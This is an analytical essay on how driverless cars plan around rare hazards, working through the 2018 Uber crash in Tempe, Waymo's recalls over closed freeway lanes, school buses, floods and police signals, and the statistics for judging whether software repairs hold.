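A wrong damage score can also lead to a bad decision. In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in an alley hit a telephone pole at 8 mph. Engadget reports that the software had given the pole a low damage score and not accounted for the alley's hard edge. A low damage score means a small C_hit in the formula. If C_hit were 10 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 9%, and the car would ignore an 8% chance of a solid pole.

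When a car chooses the wrong manoeuvre, investigators may find it hard to tell whether it misjudged the probability of a hazard or gave that hazard the wrong priority. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says Waymo's cars could drive at speed into motorway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Better detection would fix only the failure to recognise the zone.

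### Waiting for another reading

Engineers can filter out many false alarms by requiring the detector to report an obstacle several times in a row before the car brakes hard. With the detector in the example, the chance that the obstacle is real is about 1% after one report, 50% after two and 99% after three. If the sensors take ten readings a second, waiting for the second and third reports takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 63 km/h travels 3.5 m. This delay is worth accepting because it removes nearly all the false alarms.

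Successive readings can share an error, however, just as two sensors can. A cloud of spray may return laser pulses in every reading for a second or more. If engineers made the car wait long enough to rule out spray, it would react just as late to a real lorry. A car that entered the bend at 68 km/h and started braking one second late would hit the lorry at about 38 km/h.

A filter also produces more misses. If rain and darkness reduced the chance of detecting the lorry to 70% per reading, three readings in a row would all detect it only 34% of the time. The filter would often have to start again while the car kept moving. The car could recover some of the lost time by braking gently after the first report and hard after the third.

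### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber's engineers chose a one-second delay for a test car that later killed a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a lit, dry road away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving, had been travelling at about 45 mph with a human operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the impact.

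| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between staying still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
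| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also assumed that unknown objects were stationary and counted them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. The sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds, and her successive positions would have shown that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane, however the software classified it.

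The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross the road, although it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a comment on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that any proper search for hazards would have exposed the unsuitable categories. That is probably true, but better categories would not have been enough if the software still discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her category.

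At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose to steer round her on the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

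During that second Uber relied mainly on the operator, but the system did not alert her when the suppression began. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. When the suppression ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from impact. Its design did not allow maximum braking just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and it was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

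The cost comparison gives little support to that last design choice. If braking prevents only a fraction r of the harm, the threshold for braking becomes C_brake/(C_brake + rC_hit). With the earlier costs, braking that prevents half the harm is worthwhile when the chance of an object is above 0.002, and by this stage a collision was almost certain.

The seconds before the one-second suppression probably mattered more than the suppression itself, which has become the best-known part of the case. A rough calculation suggests that braking within Uber's limits from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to about 30 to 35 mph, because the braking force could build up only gradually. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 m) away and could have stopped within about 42 m under the same limits. If the planner had assigned even a 5% chance to the object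 crossing the road, that would have been fifty times the braking threshold in the example.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. Uber also let the software brake as hard as its limits allowed when a collision was unavoidable.

### A police officer hidden by traffic

A car can also make a mistake when it recognises something correctly but then loses sight of it. Waymo's recall 26E087 followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises the company's filing. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

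Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall appears to cover Waymo's entire driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

AutoSpies suggests that the car "forgot" the officer's instruction. The published accounts do not explain what happened inside the software, which could instead have stored the instruction but treated it as expired. Either way, when a passing vehicle hides an officer, that is not evidence that the officer has changed the signal.

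The planner should therefore have kept an estimate of whether the instruction still applied. Suppose it was 99% likely to apply when the officer disappeared from view, and officers hold traffic for 30 seconds on average. The chance that it still applied would fall to about 90% after three seconds and 71% after ten. A planner that used only the latest image would have no record of the instruction once the officer was out of view.

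The car also needed an estimate for the vehicle it had not yet seen. The junction looked clear because the obstruction hid part of it, so the planner needed to distinguish an area with no vehicle from an area the car could not see.

Keeping track of a signal does not help if the planner gives it too little weight. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. In explaining the defect, the filing mentions that Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up buses. The cars may therefore have detected the signal throughout but given too much weight to getting out of the way.

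### Planning with beliefs

Engineers call a set of probabilities about the surroundings a belief. The standard mathematical framework for planning with one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Behind the lorry, a POMDP would have these parts:

- The states, s, are the possible situations, such as "the other lane is empty" or "a van is 90 m away".
- The actions, a, include waiting, creeping forward and passing.
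- The transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), give the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after an action.
- The observations, o, are what the sensors might report, with probabilities O(o | s′, a).
- The cost, c(s, a), covers delay, broken traffic rules and crashes.

After each action and observation, the planner updates its belief b with the formula

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

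where N makes the new probabilities add up to one. The sum predicts how the situation may have changed, and the first term corrects that prediction using the latest observation. If a van hides the officer, the sensors report the same thing whether the order to stop still applies or not. The correction then has no effect, and the belief changes only because officers eventually release traffic.

The planner then looks for the action with the lowest expected cost, both now and later:

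V(b) = minₐ [Σₛ b(s) c(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

V(b) is the lowest expected total cost from belief b, and γ is a number between zero and one that gives less weight to later costs. The second sum covers everything the car might observe next and how it would respond. The planner can therefore favour creeping forward, which may increase the immediate risk but can reveal whether passing is safe. The simple braking threshold gives no value to information the car could gather.

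If the model is correct and the planner solves the equation exactly, no other way of choosing actions has a lower expected cost. The car may still crash, because a low expected cost can include a small chance of disaster.

Planners also cannot compute an exact solution for most traffic scenes. With five actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking six steps ahead produces 15.6 billion sequences. Planners therefore often use a sample of possible situations. A random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing a danger with a probability of 0.001, about the level at which the car should brake. Developers can deliberately include more dangerous situations and adjust their weights to compensate, but only if they know which situations to include.

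### Planning for the worst hidden vehicle

A worst-case planner assumes that a vehicle is just out of view, travelling at the highest reasonable speed, and rejects any path on which that vehicle could hit the car. The RSS rule for hidden road works the same way. The planner therefore doesn't need to estimate how likely a hidden vehicle is.

Passing the lorry means covering 35 m at 5 m/s, which takes 7 seconds. An oncoming car at 60 km/h covers 117 m in that time. To pass without relying on the other driver to brake, the driverless car needs to see 152 m of the other lane (117 m plus its own 35 m), but it can see only 60 m. To pass safely with that view, it would have to cover the 35 m in 1.5 seconds, averaging 84 km/h from a standing start. A worst-case planner would therefore never pass on its own.

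The guarantee is stronger than a POMDP's. If no hidden vehicle exceeds the assumed limits, none can hit the car on a path the planner accepts. But a motorcycle travelling at 90 km/h would exceed the assumed limit of 60 km/h, and allowing for it would increase the required view to 210 m.

Planners can reduce this caution by keeping track of which hidden vehicles are still possible. Suppose a parked van hides 20 m of a lane, but the car has a clear view of the lane at both ends of the van. Any vehicle moving at 5 m/s or more must come out within four seconds. If none does, the planner can rule out everything except slower or stationary vehicles. On the mountain road, the far end of the hidden stretch is also out of view, so new vehicles can keep entering it unseen, and watching for longer would never prove that the other lane was clear.

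At the junction on 8 May, a worst-case planner might have prevented the collision even without remembering the officer. It would have had to allow for a vehicle behind the large obstruction, so the car would have stayed back or moved forward only while it could still stop safely.

Under worst-case planning, however, waiting behind the lorry is unsafe, because the next driver to come round the bend from behind fails to brake and hits the stopped car. The planner may therefore reject every option if developers apply the method to traffic from both directions. If they apply it only to oncoming traffic, the car will wait, but only because the planner does not account for the danger from behind.

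### Limiting the chance of a collision

A third approach, chance-constrained planning, allows a small risk of collision. Developers set a maximum probability, and the planner chooses the best-scoring path that stays below it. Unlike a worst-case planner, it can treat a quiet road differently from a busy one.

Which manoeuvres a limit on crash risk allows depends on whether it applies to a moment, a manoeuvre or a whole trip. Suppose passing the lorry has a 0.57% chance of a crash and waiting ten minutes has a 0.5% chance. A limit of 0.1% per manoeuvre would rule out both, and the developers would have to specify what the car does when no option is acceptable.

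Suppose the planner checks the risk ten times a second and accepts up to 0.001% at each check. Passing takes 70 checks, with an average risk of about 0.008% each, so the planner rejects it. Waiting takes 6,000 checks, with an average risk of about 0.00008% each, so the planner accepts it. The total risks are nearly equal, but limiting the risk at each check favours the manoeuvre that spreads its risk over a longer time.

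The method guarantees that the estimated risk stays below the limit, but the actual risk may be higher. If a manoeuvre has an estimated crash risk of 0.1%, the rule of three implies that developers would need about 3,000 representative cases without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that the actual risk is no higher. They are unlikely to have that many cases of cars passing lorries on wet mountain bends, so they would have to rely partly on simulation and on assumptions about other drivers.

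Those assumptions can be badly wrong. At the usual thirty vehicles an hour in each direction, the chance that an oncoming vehicle arrives during the 7-second pass is 5.7%. At 600 an hour, during the motorway diversion, it would be 69%, and a planner still using the usual figure would underestimate it by a factor of twelve.

### Passing the lorry or waiting behind it

The 5.7% is 1 − e^(−7/120), where 120 is the average number of seconds between vehicles at thirty an hour. This is an approximation because it ignores the empty 60 m in view, which makes a meeting less likely, and the car's own movement towards oncoming traffic, which makes one more likely. Including both gives about 4.5%, so 5.7% is slightly cautious.

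Most meetings would not end in a crash, because one or both drivers could brake. If p is now the chance that a meeting ends in a crash, the risk of a crash from passing is 0.057p.

If the car waits ten minutes for help, about five vehicles will come round the bend behind it. Let q be the chance that any one of them hits the stopped car. The expected number of crashes is 5q, so if the two kinds of crash are equally severe, waiting is worse than passing when

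5q > 0.057p, or q > 0.011p

If one meeting in ten ended in a crash, waiting would be worse once more than about one driver in 900 failed to stop. If every meeting ended in a crash, the threshold would be about one in 90. The road is invented and nobody has measured p or q, but the calculation shows that even a small chance of following drivers failing to stop can make "stop and wait" the worse choice.

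Assuming that both crashes are equally severe favours passing, since a head-on crash could be worse than one from behind. If it were twice as bad, q would have to exceed 0.023p for passing to be safer. The comparison also counts only crashes that involve the driverless car. A driver who comes round the bend too fast to stop for it might have hit the lorry anyway, so the extra danger the waiting car creates for everyone on the road is less than 5q.

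If the car passed more slowly, at 7 km/h, it would need 18 seconds to cover the 35 m, and its chance of meeting an oncoming vehicle would rise from 5.7% to 14%. But both vehicles could stop in a shorter distance, so p would fall. The slower pass is safer only if p falls by more than about 60%.

Creeping forward to see involves a similar trade-off. Suppose the car spends ten seconds edging 10 m forward, partly in the other lane, until it can see 110 m ahead. The remaining 25 m takes 5 seconds at 5 m/s, during which an oncoming vehicle at 60 km/h covers 83 m. The two distances add up to 108 m, which is within the car's view, so it can finish the manoeuvre without relying on the other driver.

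The danger now comes during the ten seconds of creeping, when the car has an 8% chance of meeting a vehicle, higher than if it passed immediately. But the car is moving at walking pace and takes up only part of the lane, so a meeting should be less likely to end in a crash. Creeping is the safer way to pass if the chance that a meeting ends in a crash is below about 0.7p. If the view opens up while the car is still in its own lane, the car can gain the information at almost no risk. Moving up close behind a tall lorry, however, may hide more of the other lane.

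A signal from someone who can see further round the bend changes the answer much more. Suppose the lorry's driver walks ahead and waves the car through. If the driver gives this signal 99% of the time when the road is clear and 5% when a vehicle is coming, the wave lowers the chance of meeting a vehicle from 5.7% to 0.3%. Waiting is then worse if q exceeds 0.0006p.

The planner has to estimate whether a signal from someone directing traffic is reliable. Hogan asks what a driverless car should do if that person isn't a police officer, or disappears from view. On the mountain road, a lorry driver with a clear view could be a better guide than an officer without one, though the lorry driver's signal might not have the same legal force.

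How long the car should rely on a signal also depends on whether it was to stop or to go. If the lorry driver can see traffic 12 seconds before it arrives and passing takes 7 seconds, a signal to go is reliable for only about 5 seconds after the car loses sight of the driver. A signal to stop should remain in force for longer, because obeying it after the road has cleared usually only delays the car. If developers gave both signals the same expiry time, the car would either act on a signal to go after it had become unreliable or disregard a signal to stop too soon.

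The lorry driver could instead walk back round the bend and warn the traffic behind, which would lower q and make waiting safer. Suppose p is 0.1, q is 0.001, and the warning prevents nine out of ten crashes from behind.

| Where the lorry driver stands | Passing | Waiting ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the lorry, giving no signal | 57 crashes in 10,000 | 50 crashes in 10,000 |
| Ahead, signalling when the road is clear | 3 crashes in 10,000 | 50 crashes in 10,000 |
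| Behind, warning traffic | 57 crashes in 10,000 | 5 crashes in 10,000 |

With these figures, one person on foot, either behind the car or ahead of it, reduces the danger by at least 90%, as long as the car responds correctly to where that person is standing. If the driver has gone back to warn traffic, the car should wait. If the driver is ahead and waving the car through, a car that refuses to move faces the same danger from behind as it would without the signal.

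## Whether repairs hold

When a driverless car mishandles a stalled lorry, its developers can change the software and update every car in the fleet within weeks. All five views of rare emergencies rely on this to some extent. Developers who list dangers add the one they missed, those who train networks collect more examples, and those who rely on the car stopping can keep their cars off that kind of road. The calculations for fleets A, B and C used a stronger assumption, that developers fix the software perfectly for each kind of surprise the first time a car meets it.

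Waymo's recalls provide public evidence for testing that assumption. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report the defect, the events that revealed it, and the planned remedy to NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars, so its recalls usually consist of a software update, a new limit on where the cars may drive, or both.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began using freeways in three areas in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's filing for recall 26E035, in the 2 July version published by NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, one on the 11th and five on the 19th, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

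On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update, installed between 16 and 29 June, improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that freeway rides for passengers resumed in late July, beginning in Phoenix.

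The cars then entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

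California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed out that an earlier restriction and earlier corrections had not prevented two new incidents, which Kelety (2026) dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered a construction zone. In the second, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding traffic back on a San Francisco freeway. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

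Waymo suspended freeway service in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month it was still working on a final remedy.

A missing requirement probably doesn't explain the closed-lane events. Roadworks are an obvious freeway hazard, and Waymo had been dealing with them since April at the latest. Its June filing gives the cause as wrong priorities, failed recognition, or both. For example, a planner that gives too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind could make a car that comes upon cones at full speed drive through a gap instead of braking hard. The phrase Wilkins quotes from the November filing, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, puts more emphasis on recognition. The June update may therefore have corrected the priorities without fully fixing recognition, but the published accounts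 don't settle this.

The car that tried to pass the police is a better candidate for a missing requirement. Waymo's June update improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, the improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Police can also hold traffic back on an open road, where the improvement might not have applied. Koopman's fifth premise, that each fix removes only the kind of surprise that prompted it, predicts such a gap. The gap could matter on the mountain road as well. Hogan notes that police sometimes use the manoeuvre to slow traffic before it reaches a crash round a blind corner, so a car that got past them would reach the stalled lorry at the speed they were trying to prevent.

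### Thirteen entries and eleven entries

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The June update evidently did not solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. If the cars drove the same distance on freeways per day in both periods, the rate per mile fell by about a fifth. If they drove twice as far per day in the second period, it fell by about 60%. Daily freeway distance probably increased, because the fleet grew between the two periods and Waymo added freeway service in Miami in May and Austin in September.

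The counts also exaggerate the number of separate failures. Seven of the 13 entries in spring happened in one area on one day, and five others happened in Phoenix on another day. When several cars with the same software pass the same badly recognised cones, developers learn about only one closure. Counting closures where at least one car went wrong would be more informative than counting cars.

Accounts of the November filing list no entries for the roughly two months between the return of passengers in late July and the end of September. If no events occurred in that time, the repair would have looked successful. But by the rule of three, two months without an event show only that the true rate is below about 1.5 a month, with 95% confidence. The next five weeks had eight entries, a far higher rate. Either something changed in October, such as the software, the amount of roadworks or the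 number of cars, or the filing covers only events from October onward.

In June, Koopman criticised the earlier repairs in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, arguing that this was the third time a quick fix at Waymo had led to further incidents and a recall, after cases involving flooded roads and school buses. He thinks a company that put safety first would have begun an urgent investigation after the single event on 11 April, although he acknowledges that Waymo doesn't say whether it did. The October and November entries strengthen his case because they came after a remedy that Waymo had taken weeks to prepare, not just after a stopgap.

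### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo designed its cars to do this, and also to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. According to the recall filing that NHTSA published, the new method sometimes caused a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus to classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

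A change to a different part of the software exposed a conflict between two existing rules, one about stopping and one about getting out of the way. An engineer who reviewed only those two rules in August would have found nothing to correct.

Waymo noticed the problem through its own monitoring and sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November. The update made its cars prioritise staying still for the bus over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions. It believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company filed a recall in December.

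The school district in Austin, Texas, was not reassured. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer wrote that five of 19 documented violations had occurred after Waymo told the district, on 5 November, that it was updating the software. But Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, which makes those five violations weaker evidence that the update failed.

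Later violations can't be explained that way. The district's count had reached 23 by late January, and Education Week (2026) reports that violations continued after the December recall. On 12 January, a Waymo car passed a bus that was picking up pupils, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Every car had received the update eight weeks earlier.

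A violation after the update doesn't prove that the update failed. In one January case, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, the car drove on because a remote agent had given it wrong information. Changing the software's priorities would not have prevented that mistake. The remedy was to change the agents' training and which questions the car was allowed to ask them.

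Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to take a simpler precaution and keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school. In an email on 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Restricting the hours would have protected pupils whatever the cause of each violation, but it would have suspended service when many people want to travel.

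On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the inquiry is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

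"Most" can mean very different things depending on when the incidents happened. Waymo completed the update eight weeks after the first known violation from this fault and almost 51 weeks before the inquiry began. Suppose four-fifths of the incidents happened after the update. If those incidents were spread over the whole 51 weeks, the weekly rate fell by more than a third. If they all happened by the end of March, the weekly rate rose by about two-thirds until then and dropped to zero afterward. The second possibility would fit Waymo's statement about citations and would mean that a later change, rather than the recall remedy, had solved the problem.

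A lack of citations is also weaker evidence that a repair has held than a lack of violations would be. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations and the school district reported them to the police. A car that passes a bus without a camera may never get a citation. Schools were also on holiday for part of the period since March.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove in. The filing that NHTSA published doesn't give a cause. Since the car recognized the hazard well enough to slow down, it may have had no requirement to stop, or that requirement may have conflicted with another that discouraged stopping. A conflict is plausible because Waymo says the defect affects only faster roads, where a stopped car is in more danger from traffic behind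 it.

Waymo responded the same day, 20 April, by restricting where and in what weather its cars could drive, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restriction did not change how a car behaved once it reached deep water. NHTSA told Waymo that it had not yet supplied a remedy and had to amend its report. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News, so the restriction had apparently not been enough.

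Restricting the operational design domain is the quickest repair, and it deals with every cause at once. It fails when the company can't tell in advance where the danger will be. A flood can fill a dip in the road within minutes, and a road crew can set out cones that no map shows. Waymo avoided this weakness by leaving freeways altogether, which doesn't require predicting which lanes will be closed. The restriction of 6 November was meant to keep most of the service running, but the next entries came three days later.

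### Why the record may look worse than it is

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn's 11 closed-lane events, but that is too few events to establish much about how dangerous they were. If an entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The chance per entry could therefore be anywhere from nearly zero to about one in four. Most of these closures may also have had few workers near the cars, and future closures may have more.

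The events were rare as a share of all trips. Waymo told CBS News that it provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets alone. At that rate, it would have completed nearly 2.9 million trips in the 40 days of the autumn entries, with one entry for about every 260,000 trips. Potter reports that a Waymo spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But most trips never come near a closed freeway lane, so this rate is weak evidence of how a car behaves when it reaches one. The DMV was concerned about the people working behind the cones, whose risk depends on what cars do at each closure.

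A repair can also reach a whole fleet quickly, whereas one human driver learning not to pass a school bus doesn't improve anyone else's driving. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days for the school-bus recall and 3,871 in two weeks for the June recall. An update can spread a new fault just as quickly, as the August release did when it reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

The recalls are visible partly because companies have to report defects. A Waymo spokesperson described the two November filings as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Human drivers don't report steering through cones to a regulator, and no agency counts how often they repeat the mistake. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counted six recalls up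 to June, but a more secretive company with the same faults could have fewer.

Some repairs seem to have lasted. Waymo's 2024 recalls followed collisions with a towed pickup truck and a telephone pole, and its recalls over school buses, floods, closed lanes and police signals concerned different faults. This is consistent with a permanent repair, although a few recurrences might not have led to a recall. The repair for the recall over a police officer hidden by traffic is too recent to judge, because Waymo completed that update only on 6 November.

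Recall dates also don't reliably show when a fault existed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo systems that ran software older than the version released on 7 November 2024, but Waymo filed the report in May 2025, six months after that release.

Stationary obstacles now account for a much smaller share of remote assistance requests at Motional, another developer. This also suggests that repairs hold, though the total number of requests is unknown.

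### When a new release undoes an old repair

The school-bus fault shows how a software release can break behaviour that used to work. If releases can also undo repairs, the forecasts for the invented fleets were too optimistic, especially for rare surprises.

Suppose each attempt at a repair works half the time, and developers try again whenever the surprise recurs. A kind that occurs once in m miles then stays unrepaired for an average of 2m miles. Suppose also that the company issues a new release every 10 million miles, and that each release has a 1% chance of undoing any given repair. A repair then lasts L = 1 billion miles on average. In the long run, the kind is unrepaired for this share of the time:

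2m/(2m + L)

The table gives the share of the original surprises that remain in the long run. The share is tiny for fleet A's common surprises, because developers notice a broken repair almost immediately. It is a sixth for fleet B's surprises, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles.

| Chance that a release undoes a given repair | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 17% | 17% |
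| 0.01% | Practically none | 0.2% | 0.4% |

With the higher chance, fleets B and C reach a ceiling of the kind Koopman described, even though the world never changes and no new surprises appear. Fleet B would meet a surprise about every 60,000 miles, however far it drove. With the lower chance, it would meet one about every 5 million miles.

Developers can lower the chance that a repaired failure returns by turning every such failure into a test and running all the tests before each release. This is a strong reason to keep a list of known dangers, even for developers who don't believe a list can be complete. But the tests have to cover the situation broadly. A test that ends two seconds after the car stops for a school bus could have missed the fault in the August release, because a car could stop correctly and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

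Repairs can also conflict. Developers have reason to make cars quicker to get out of the way after some have held up ambulances or blocked a junction, but also to make them stay put after some have passed stopped school buses. On the mountain road, a developer who wanted fewer cars stuck behind lorries might rank "do not block the road" above "do not cross a solid line". If the same ranking applied to every large stationary vehicle in the lane, the car might pull out round a school bus. The repair would also need a way to distinguish lorries from school buses, because the ranking alone can't.

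### What would show that repairs are adding up

A company could show that a repair holds by publishing how many times its cars met the situation and how many times they failed. For closed lanes, it would count each closure once, however many cars passed it, and give separate figures for each software release. Suppose that before a repair, cars entered one in 1,000 of the closures they met. To show with 95% confidence that the repair had cut this rate to below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 closures with no entries. A fleet that met 2,000 closures a week would need 15 weeks, nearly twice as long as the apparently quiet period after Waymo's cars returned to freeways.

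That would settle whether one repair worked, but a company could repair every known fault and still meet new ones at the same rate. To show that its repairs are reducing failures overall, it would also have to publish the number of serious failures per million miles, separated into new kinds, those that recurred because a repair was incomplete, and those that came back after a later release. If most failures are of new kinds and their rate hardly falls, the fleet resembles fleet B. If most are recurring, there may be few kinds of rare failure, but the repairs are poor, and better engineering could help quickly. Some failures recurred in Waymo's 2026 record, but nobody outside the company can calculate these rates without the distances driven and the harmless encounters.

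California can ask for some evidence that Waymo's repairs hold, because the DMV says the company can return to the state's freeways once it has shown that its corrections are effective. That includes showing that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can count both the closures its software handles correctly and those where a person has to take over.

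## What counts as adequate

Two people can accept every fact about Waymo's record and still disagree about its cars. One calls them adequate because they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. The other calls them inadequate because they kept driving between cones into roadworks. The two are applying different standards. Lawmakers, companies and engineers mainly use four:

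- The fleet has fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have over the same distance.
- The car does no worse than a careful and competent driver in each situation.
- The developer has dealt with every reasonably foreseeable danger.
- The developer has written a reasoned safety case, and an independent assessor has accepted it.

### Fewer injuries than human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

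| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts here are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals from those counts. The intervals reflect chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes but no uncertainty in the human figures.

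Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of distance driven in the areas where Waymo's cars operate. They included only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. They also raised the human injury figure, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The result does not depend on that last adjustment. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 and the reduction 74%.

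Waymo has published the data behind the comparison, and its methods have passed peer review. But *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that some safety advocates considered the data incomplete. Waymo's description of its method confirms several gaps. The comparison leaves out freeways, so the closed-lane events do not appear. It also counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, to match the way police records count vehicles. It would miss a driver who swerved round a stopped Waymo car and hit a rock face, or an ambulance held up at a junction. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough for one.

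The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 12 crashes at junctions that inflated an airbag, where human drivers would have had 241. In the same category of severity, they had 34 front-to-rear crashes against an expected 57, and nine head-on crashes against an expected 13, though the head-on difference could be due to chance. A car waiting behind the stalled lorry risks a crash from behind, and one that crosses the line risks a head-on crash. Waymo's advantage is therefore well below its average in the two types of crash that matter most on the mountain road. Waymo's cars probably couldn't have avoided some of these crashes, such as when another driver ran into one at a red light.

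Even a correct average is weak evidence of how cars handle a rare emergency. Suppose five of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers would have happened near vehicles stalled past blind bends, and Waymo's cars had 50 such crashes. If the cars kept their usual record everywhere else, their total would rise to about 232, and the overall reduction would still be 77%. A developer's cars could therefore handle the lorry very badly without the headline figure revealing it. The actual figure contains almost no evidence about the lorry, because city streets have few blind mountain bends.

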